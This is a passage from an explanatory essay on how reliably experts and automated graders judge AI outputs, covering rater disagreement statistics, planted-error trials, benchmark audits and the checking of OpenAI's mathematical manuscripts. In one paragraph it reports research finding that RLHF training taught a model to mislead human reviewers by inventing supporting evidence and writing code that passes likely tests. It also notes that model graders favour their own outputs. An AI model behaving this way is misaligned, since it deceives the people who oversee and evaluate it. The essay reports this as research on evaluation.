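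| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. They were 0.39 for requests with reducible uncertainty, about 2.55 times the 0.15 for requests with none. Medical uncertainty alone left the odds almost unchanged, at 1.01 times (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). This makes sense if physicians know when medicine has no firm answer and agree that a good reply should state this. When a request leaves out the patient's age, each physician has to assume one, and their assumptions may differ.

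Borgohain and Mariathas are cautious about the practical value of this finding, because the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variance in disputes. They conclude that much of the disagreement is structural. That seems too pessimistic, because a factor that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect on the number of disputes. Even if every case had the same chance of a dispute, some pairs of physicians would disagree and others wouldn't, and no feature of the case could explain which. If better requests brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, total disputes in these 8,526 cases would fall by nearly a third.

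Whether better requests would have this effect is less certain. Answers to requests that lack context may also be judged on different criteria, and criteria about asking the user for context had the highest dispute rate of any group, 30.0%. A fair test would add the missing facts to a random half of the requests and have physicians judge new answers to all of them on the same criteria.

The disputes were hard to predict from the text. A model that used features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So developers can't rely on such features to decide in advance which cases need a third physician.

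### When the standard itself is in dispute

Three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) differed much more systematically. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, they rated 360 model replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors, using five-point scales. Psychiatrist A gave an average rating of 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64.

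Ratings differed most on whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4. In interviews afterwards, C said that a high rating required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

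The two psychiatrists were answering different questions, although C's ratings alone make C look like a strict reviewer. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. The conflict about what an AI should say may well be irreducible, but much of the disagreement about the ratings could be reduced. Both psychiatrists could surely agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. A developer could ask those two questions separately, then decide openly which of them matters.

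The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies to people with ADHD, possibly because how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal user is a hard clinical question. But the difference in average deviation was small, at 0.14 points on the five-point scale. There were also only three psychiatrists, recruited for their different backgrounds, so their ratings can't show how common each view is in the profession.

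Reviewers can also agree well on one criterion and poorly on another when judging the same material. In the emotional support study by Chi and colleagues, two clinically trained raters had a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on whether it offered a new way of seeing the situation, and 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's account. Since the raters and replies were the same, most of the difference probably comes from the criteria. With 60 replies, though, the true value for the last criterion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

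Agreement also depends on how much text a reviewer judges at once. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. On a version of kappa, agreement about correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, while agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. A false claim is usually in one sentence, so judging that sentence alone helps. But a sentence about side effects can seem irrelevant until the physician considers the purpose of the rest of the answer.

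Sentence-by-sentence marking took 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Bologna and colleagues found that marking three sentences gave ratings close to those from marking six, which would save most of the extra time. But a physician who marks only three sentences can't find errors in the rest, so this works better for comparing models than for checking an answer that a patient will read.

### How the statistic changes the picture

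Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is defined as

α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

where *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement that would result from shuffling the same verdicts at random among the answers. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. A negative value means that reviewers disagreed more than chance would predict. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of reviewers, even if some of them skipped answers, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Jafari and colleagues use a common rule that data with an alpha below 0.67 is too unreliable for drawing conclusions.

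For HealthBench, the observed disagreement of 22.5% and the chance figure of 35.4% give an alpha of about 0.36. The same verdicts give 77.5% agreement. Randolph's kappa, the version Bologna and colleagues use, assumes that chance would produce each verdict equally often, and would be 0.55. All three figures are correct, so a company that wanted its data to look reliable could report the 77.5%, and a critic could report the 0.36.

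The contrast is even sharper in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). Three experts each answered multiple-choice questions about research papers on a virus that might cause breast cancer. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 310 of the 336 questions (92%), but alpha was 0.34.

A majority of two out of three is easy to reach. If three people choose at random among four options, at least two will match 62.5% of the time. With three options, the figure is 78%, and with two, a majority is certain. The 92% also counts a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. The low alpha, however, overstates disagreement if it treats every mismatch between options as equally serious. Experts directly contradicted each other on only four questions, for example about whether a paper supported or refuted the virus's role in cancer.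 More often, they interpreted the evidence differently without reaching opposite conclusions. The paper overstates the agreement when it calls it strong, but an alpha of 0.34 alone would make the experts look more divided than they were.

Like kappa, alpha falls when nearly every item deserves the same verdict. In *TS-Skill* (2026), three AI models wrote questions about charts and measurements, and ten reviewers judged whether the questions were acceptable. The share of questions accepted by at least 80% of reviewers rose from 88% for the weakest model to 97% for the strongest. Raw agreement stayed at 90% to 92%, but alpha fell from 0.25 to −0.01.

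The choice of models has a similar effect. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that reviewers agreed more when they compared very different systems than when they compared the best ones. Agreement between experts comparing a strong model with a weak one is therefore poor evidence of how well they could tell two leading models apart.

### Disagreement larger than the effect under test

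*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models plan medical research better with a package of written procedures and analysis tools. Two experts rated 21 plans for predicting which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy, without knowing which plans were made with the package. On a seven-point scale, the 12 plans made with it averaged 5.50 and the nine made without it averaged 5.11, a difference of 0.39. The two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by more than that, 0.67 on average.

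That comparison is alarming, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the result. Random differences between experts largely average out over many plans, so a study with 1,000 plans could easily detect an effect of 0.39. The 95% confidence interval is better evidence. It ran from −0.04 to 0.90, so the package may have helped a lot or not at all.

The more serious problem is that the two experts didn't rank the plans alike. Yao and colleagues measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in ratings comes from real differences between the plans. It was −0.15, so a plan that one expert rated above average was, if anything, slightly more likely to be rated below average by the other. A negative value can occur by chance in a small sample of similar plans, but it provides no evidence that the experts were judging the same quality. The researchers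 all work for the company whose package they tested, but they describe the result as exploratory and report that the disagreement exceeded the effect.

### What more reviewers buy

If reviewers' mistakes are independent, averaging several ratings cancels some of them out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. With *r* as the reliability of one rating, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real differences between answers, the reliability of the mean of *k* ratings is

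*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.43, the mean of three has 1.29 / 1.86, or about 0.69. Each further reviewer adds less:

| Reliability of one rating | Mean of 2 | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The first row may be optimistic for medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas quote 0.43 as the reliability between clinicians in *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests. But *MedHELM* calculated that figure for an average of clinicians' ratings, after rescaling them to remove differences in strictness. If the average was over two clinicians, a single rating would have a reliability of only about 0.27. A single rating by the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had almost the same reliability, 0.269, and the mean of all three psychiatrists' ratings had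 a reliability of 0.525, as the formula predicts.

A more reliable mean isn't necessarily more accurate. If every physician overlooks the same drug interaction, the mean of ten ratings will be as wrong as a single rating, but their agreement will make it look very reliable. Averaging also can't reconcile two standards. When psychiatrist A rates a reply 4 for its clarity about AI and C rates it 2, the mean of 3 represents neither view.

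To estimate a model's average score, a developer usually does better to buy ratings of more answers than more ratings per answer. With the rough HealthBench split above, 3,000 cases judged once would give a pass rate accurate to within about 1.5 points, compared with about two points for 1,000 cases judged three times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same for ranking systems, where single ratings of more documents produced more stable rankings than double ratings of half as many.

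Several reviewers per answer are worth paying for when each verdict matters, as in an answer key, or when the developer wants to know how opinion divides. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the best balance between more raters per item and more items depended on the measure used to compare models. With one measure of average error, separating two similar models took at least 25 raters for each of 1,000 items. A simple count of wins benefited more from extra items.

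These calculations are too optimistic because they don't account for a reviewer's strictness. A strict reviewer who marks 200 answers is strict on all 200, so the marks aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons of two models from real ratings of offensive or unsafe text. In one collection, the same people had rated each batch of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but taking them into account raised the number to 2,500. The raters were members of the public, so these numbers may not apply to experts. The problem could be worse with experts, because a project that can afford only three specialists depends heavily on each one's habits.

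An easy precaution is to have every reviewer mark answers from every model. A strict reviewer then lowers every model's scores by a similar amount, so the comparison between models stays fair even if the scores are too low.

### Ways of handling disagreement

Most projects reduce several verdicts to one. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of published datasets, majority vote was the most common method, at 34%. For 46% of the labelling datasets, the publications explained how disagreements were settled either unclearly or not at all.

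The choice can change a model's score considerably. If every HealthBench case is treated as having two physician graders, both passed about 66% of cases, both failed about 12%, and they disagreed on about 22%.

| Method | Pass rate | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Discard disputed cases | 85% | The cases that are hardest to judge |
| Add a third physician and take the majority | Between 66% and 88% | How many verdicts were two to one |
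| Let an adjudicator decide | Between 66% and 88% | That another expert might have decided differently |
| Report the spread | 66% to 88% | Which disputes were mistakes and which were differences of opinion |

Of the ways to handle disagreement, discarding disputed cases gives the cleanest data but can distort the results most. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in short sections of chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. The reviewers were unanimous on about 1,339 sections and judged that only six of those contained an error. If the 402 disputed sections were discarded, chatbots would appear to make almost no mistakes, and an error-detection program would have only six errors left to find. *ProcessBench*, which discarded about 30% of its solutions, probably lost some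 subtle errors in the same way.

A majority vote uses all the cases, but it can give one person far more influence than the others. Suppose a developer had counted a psychiatrist's rating of 3 or more for clarity about AI as a pass. Psychiatrist A would have passed every reply and C would have failed at least 92% of them, so B would have decided nearly every result. The record would show a panel of three, and readers couldn't tell that A's and C's votes had cancelled each other out.

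Adjudication can correct oversights, because the adjudicator sees the point that one reviewer raised and the other missed. It works less well for differences of judgement. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudicators, including the disputed ones and many that only an AI model had flagged. When two medical experts adjudicated the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time. Two fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, disagreed 33% of the time. Medical experts and fact-checkers disagreed with each other on 27% of sections, so the choice of profession also affects the final labels. The medical experts' alpha was only 0.05, partly because they rarely both found a section free of error. Adjudicators who receive only suspicious sections may also start to expect an error in each one.

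Adjudication can also mean discussion until everyone agrees, as in some of the eye-imaging studies in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. Others repeated the review until the graders agreed, or asked a senior clinician to decide. A unanimous verdict after discussion is not necessarily stronger evidence than a split vote, because it may only mean that a junior doctor gave way to a consultant. Recording everyone's verdict before the discussion would preserve evidence of any initial disagreement.

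Reporting results as a range keeps the disagreement visible. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies documents about AI tests, gives each rate as a range whose ends come from settling every disputed label one way or the other. One rate runs from 14% to 51%, and another from 0% to 45%. Ranges that wide are hard to use, and they overstate the doubt because the disputes are unlikely to all go the same way. Still, a developer comparing two models on HealthBench ought to know that a score of 77% could have been 70% or 85% with other defensible decisions about the disputed cases.

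The most useful record is the full set of verdicts, with a code in place of each reviewer's name. Publishing it takes almost no extra work, and it lets other researchers calculate the majority verdict, the spread of verdicts or each reviewer's strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas could do their analysis only because HealthBench's physicians had such codes.

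## Errors that expert reviewers miss

Other researchers can use a full set of verdicts to see where reviewers disagreed, but not to find errors that every reviewer missed. If three accountants approve the depreciation answer without noticing the salvage value, the record shows agreement. To count missed errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, so some have planted errors in a text and sent it out for review.

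### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

The classic trials tested medical journal referees. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average; 10% mentioned four or more, and 16% mentioned none.

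For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug and wrote it up with ten major errors. Referees who recommended rejecting the paper found 39% of the errors, and referees who recommended accepting it found 17%. About two thirds of all the referees missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

Training made little difference to how many errors referees found. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues gave *BMJ* referees three papers with nine major errors each, and trained some of the referees after the first paper. The referees found an average of 2.6 of these errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third.

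Referees may have seen more errors than they reported, since someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight others. But that can't explain the referees who reported nothing or recommended acceptance. Reviewers of AI answers may do better than unpaid referees because they are often paid specifically to find errors, but the trials don't justify assuming that an expert will find most of the errors in a text.

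### Wrong suggestions and planted bugs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. They could all see the mammograms, so they had the evidence they needed to reject the wrong suggestions.

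In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors reviewed the code and caught fewer of the bugs than AI models did. Inserted bugs are an imperfect substitute for natural ones, because the mistakes that people think of may be easier to recognise than the ones a model makes.

### How errors get past an expert

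The simplest reason reviewers miss errors is lack of time. The mathematicians in Pandit and colleagues' study needed about two and a half hours per proof, even with the official solutions. Few projects can pay for that, and a reviewer with 20 minutes has to accept most of a long derivation without checking it.

Convincing writing makes a short review less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers, before and after the model was trained on human approval. The training didn't make the model right more often, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming tasks. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were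 likely to try. Huyen points out that anyone can reject a book summary that is gibberish, but a reviewer may have to read the book to find the errors in a coherent one.

A reference answer saves reviewers time but can mislead them in the same way as the radiologists' suggestions. If the reference answer is wrong, a reviewer is likely to look for a mistake in a correct answer and may well settle on a step that only looks unusual. Reviewers can guard against this by working the problem themselves and recording a verdict before they see the reference answer. This takes longer, and it doesn't help if they can't solve the problem.

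Some errors are visible only to a narrow specialist. In First Proof, the mathematician who wrote one problem was ideally placed to spot the invented theorem credited to him, but a referee from a neighbouring field would have had to search his paper for it. Experience only partly protected the radiologists. Nobody seems to have measured how many more errors experts miss when they review work just outside their specialty.

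Other answers are too long or too difficult for anyone to check easily. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, avoids human grading for this reason. Judging research papers is laborious and error-prone even for people, so Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions a program can verify. This excludes most of mathematics, where the result is a proof that someone has to read.

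### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Experts wrote the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, other experts reviewed them, and the organisers offered a bounty for reports of faulty questions before settling on the final 2,500. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI agents for science, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. FutureHouse used its literature-search agent to compare the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research, and human experts checked a sample of the results. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of these answers.

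One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, each of which lasted about a millisecond, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. A chemist might reasonably deny that it was a gas or that it was part of the Earth's matter. FutureHouse blamed the adversarial selection of questions and the review process, which didn't require reviewers to verify a rationale fully if this would take more than five minutes.

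The organisers responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with an estimated 15.4% across the public set. They also started a version of the exam that they can keep correcting. The gap between 29% and 18% may come partly from different standards of proof, because a paper that contradicts an answer doesn't necessarily convince an expert that the answer is wrong. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing what its agent could find. Even by the organisers' estimate, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 85%, and errors in the answer key could account for some of the difference between two leading models' scores.

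*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted about 650 unchanged and about 1,150 after repairs, some of which changed only the explanation. It left the other 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam. They gained 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer had been wrong, so their answers had often been right when they were marked wrong.

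### Estimating what nobody found

A developer can't plant errors in every answer, but can estimate how many errors two independent reviewers both missed from the overlap between the errors each one found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a long report, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, or half. If B finds half of all errors, B's 10 must be half of the total, which is therefore 20. In general, with *a* and *b* as the numbers each reviewer found and *m* as the number in common, the estimated total is

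*N* = *ab* / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors, so an estimated four remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the lists shared 5 errors instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24 instead of 20, and if they shared 7, it would be about 17.

The method assumes that an error reviewer A found is no easier for reviewer B to find than any other. But some errors are easier to find than others. In all three papers used by Schroter and colleagues, referees found biased randomisation more often than any other error.

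| | Number | Chance that each reviewer finds one | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 10 | 80% | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hard errors | 30 | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 40 | | 11 | 6.7 |

The estimate is 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18. The reviewers have found about 15 errors between them, so they would conclude that three remain when the real number is 25. The overlap is large because both found the easy errors, and it makes them look more thorough than they are. If both reviewers have the same chance of finding any given error, the estimate comes out at about

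*N* / (1 + *c*²)

where *N* is now the true total and *c* is the standard deviation of those chances divided by their mean. It is right only when *c* is zero and every error is equally easy to find. An error that neither reviewer could ever find, such as one that requires knowledge both of them lack, is missing from the estimate altogether.

The estimate can also be too high. If reviewer A checks only the citations and reviewer B only the arithmetic, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will predict many errors that don't exist. False alarms have the same effect, so somebody has to confirm the errors before counting them. When two reviewers with similar training have read the whole text, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

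### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

In the cosine problem, a missing minus sign changed the answer from 152 to 28. Another paper that relied on the 28 would also have been wrong, even with no mistake in its own working, and a referee who read only that paper would not have found the error. Other manuscripts in the release do depend on each other. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation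 has a solution in fractions, uses two other results from the same collection.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts closely in the few days since their release, so corrections to only 17 of them don't show that the error rate is low.

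How the results were selected affects how many errors to expect. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. If the model wrote a convincing but false proof for one in 100 of the roughly 3,600 problems it couldn't solve, and nobody caught them, about 36 false results would be published, making up nearly a tenth of the collection. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that the failure rate was unknown. The number of problems attempted partly addresses this, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how it filtered the rest.

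### What the computer had checked

Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. OpenAI said it had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. That is consistent with Lean catching errors, but it is weak evidence, because a single error placed at random would more likely than not have been in an unchecked paper.

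Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean in mathematics, explains what a Lean check proves. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement of a theorem, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what the paper says. The post includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more and *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

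Misstated theorems that happen to be true are more dangerous than false ones, because they can have valid proofs. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" next to the title could easily have assumed that it did.

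The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere, so one exception disproves it. Lean accepted the proof of one exception. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers also contain a broader claim, that there are infinitely many exceptions.

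Reading a formal statement can take anywhere from a minute to months. The statement of the model's theorem on the Riemann zeta function, that it has no zeros with real part above 7/8, takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which a system from the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. In November, Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases. He thinks the successful proof is the best evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable, since most mistakes in a definition would make such a theorem false, but checking the statement was meant to be independent of the proof.

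Someone also has to run the code, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a 96-core machine from the company. Lean has also had a bug that could let a false proof through, although such a bug is far less likely to hide an error than a tired referee is to miss one.

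### Who checked the rest, and who had asked for it

Mathematicians outside OpenAI did most of the checking after the release. One reran the Lean proof of the zeta result. But as of October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the collection's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people still hadn't done the necessary tests for many papers, though its author had no reason to expect failures. Google DeepMind similarly warns that people still need to verify that each formal statement in its *Formal Papers*, a separate collection of AI-formalised research, is faithful to its source.

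First Proof's referees together spent about 12 hours on each paper, and the papers were at most 12 pages long. At that rate, reviewing 722 manuscripts would take almost 9,000 hours, or more than four working years, and the zeta paper alone has 199 pages. By comparison, the average result took the model the computing equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

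The best-known objection to the release stems from this imbalance. On October 7 the Association for Human Mathematics, an independent group of professional mathematicians, said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It called the release of more than 700 documents at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and that correcting or withdrawing papers is a normal part of research.

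In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. Aaronson is right that nobody needs an invitation to prove a theorem, so the complaint about permission is weak. But Hardy had one man's letters to read and could write back with questions. The 722 manuscripts list only "OpenAI" as their author, which Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) describes as highly unusual. A referee who gets stuck on page 40 therefore has no named person to ask. The complaint about who pays for the checking is a good one, though OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which would cover part of the cost.

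Others worry less about errors than about understanding. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote *Proofs and Prompts*, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. By that standard, even if a collection had no errors, reviewers would still need to study each proof themselves.

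### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI handled its proof about Yang–Mills theory differently. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's model produced that proof in October 2026, along with a Lean version. Before making the material public, OpenAI asked a team of outside experts, called shepherds, to understand and verify the proof, explain it, check its citations and decide how to release it, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026).

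The five experts were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. In their statements in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they rely on the computer to check that the formal proof is valid. They thought the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced, so in early November they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the ordinary written proof.

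The committee found a problem that Lean couldn't have found. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, suppose somebody promises a prime number above 10 but formally proves only that there is an odd number above 10. The proof is valid, but 15 would satisfy the theorem just as 13 would. If the number constructed in the proof is 13, the construction is correct, and a stronger test will confirm that the number is prime. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

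The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. A similar dispute followed a result by OpenAI's Astra model in August. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's first press release seemed to overlook them. A reviewer has to know the literature to notice a missing credit, and the person who knows it best may be the one who should have been cited, as happened with Richard Schwartz in First Proof.

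Five specialists spent about a month on one result. Reviewing all 372 results in the earlier release with the same care would take 1,860 reviewer assignments, and some fields may not have five qualified people. A smaller team could probably review a result with a nine-line statement, and larger teams could be kept for theorems whose definitions are new.

Many researchers objected to the delay, saying the committee was keeping the proof from them while it worked. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers then receive the proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. But they decided a group like theirs shouldn't set the policy it applies, and on November 25 they released all the remaining material they had from OpenAI. They marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about.

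## Using expert judgements to check automated graders

Five specialists spent about a month on the Yang–Mills proof. No developer can arrange that for 10,000 answers, and even 20 minutes per answer from one expert would take more than 3,300 hours. Automated graders therefore produce most scores, and experts judge a sample of the same answers so the developer can see how far to trust the grader. This check, called validation, is easy to misread because the result depends on which answers the experts see, how the study measures agreement and whose judgements it compares.

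### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI built its grader for GDPval on GPT-5 and had it choose between a model's deliverable and a professional's, as the human experts did. A judgement counts as 1 if it favours the model's work, 0 if it favours the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. With *H* for the expert's judgement and *A* for the grader's, their agreement on a deliverable is

1 − |*H* − *A*|

Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time on average, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. This five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that chose at random would agree with the experts half the time if there were no ties. OpenAI's grader beats that 50% baseline by about three quarters as much as a second expert does. A grader that called every comparison a tie would also score at least 50%, because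 a tie earns half credit when the expert picks a winner. It would score 55% if the experts called one comparison in ten a tie.

Agreement with the experts was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's. If a model loses 90% of its comparisons, a grader that always picks the professional's work will agree with the experts 90% of the time without examining either answer. A grader validated on weak models may therefore be much less reliable on strong ones.

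The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a grader from another company. In the emotional support study, Chi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max to grade replies from an OpenAI model.

The grader could not grade some tasks because it had no internet access, could run only Python code, lacked some fonts and processed sounds other than speech poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks for such reasons, so the 65.7% figure leaves out the tasks on which the grader would probably have done worst.

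Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version of GDPval that scores all 220 tasks with a panel of automated judges. The panel compares pieces of work in pairs, and the results are converted into chess-style ratings. OpenAI's 66% figure doesn't apply to this panel because the judges are different, so the panel needs its own validation.

### Why an average is easier to match

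Many studies report a correlation instead of a rate of agreement. A correlation of 1 means the grader's scores rise and fall exactly with the experts', and 0 means there is no such relation. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between 0.40 and 0.94 in 13 medical studies, with a median of 0.69.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) reports a similar figure for business advice. Sixteen practising managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rated a model's advice on ten scenarios, using four five-point scales. Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average ratings, while the average correlation between pairs of managers was 0.158. The researchers conclude that Claude agrees with the experts' overall opinion more consistently than individual experts agree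 with each other.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't prove that Claude judges advice better than a manager does. Suppose five managers rate the same advice 3, 5, 4, 5 and 3. Their average is 4, so a grader that gives it a 4 matches the average but only one of the five managers. Each manager's rating reflects personal taste and momentary carelessness as well as a view the others share. Averaging 16 ratings cancels most of the taste and carelessness, so the average is easier to match than any one manager's rating.

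The fair comparison gives a manager the same easy target. If every pair of experts has a correlation of *r*, one expert's correlation with the average of *k* others should be about

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With an *r* of 0.158 and 15 other managers, this comes to 0.34. Averaging therefore explains a large part of the gap between 0.158 and 0.715, but Claude still followed the managers' average better than a typical manager probably would have. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only ten scenarios.

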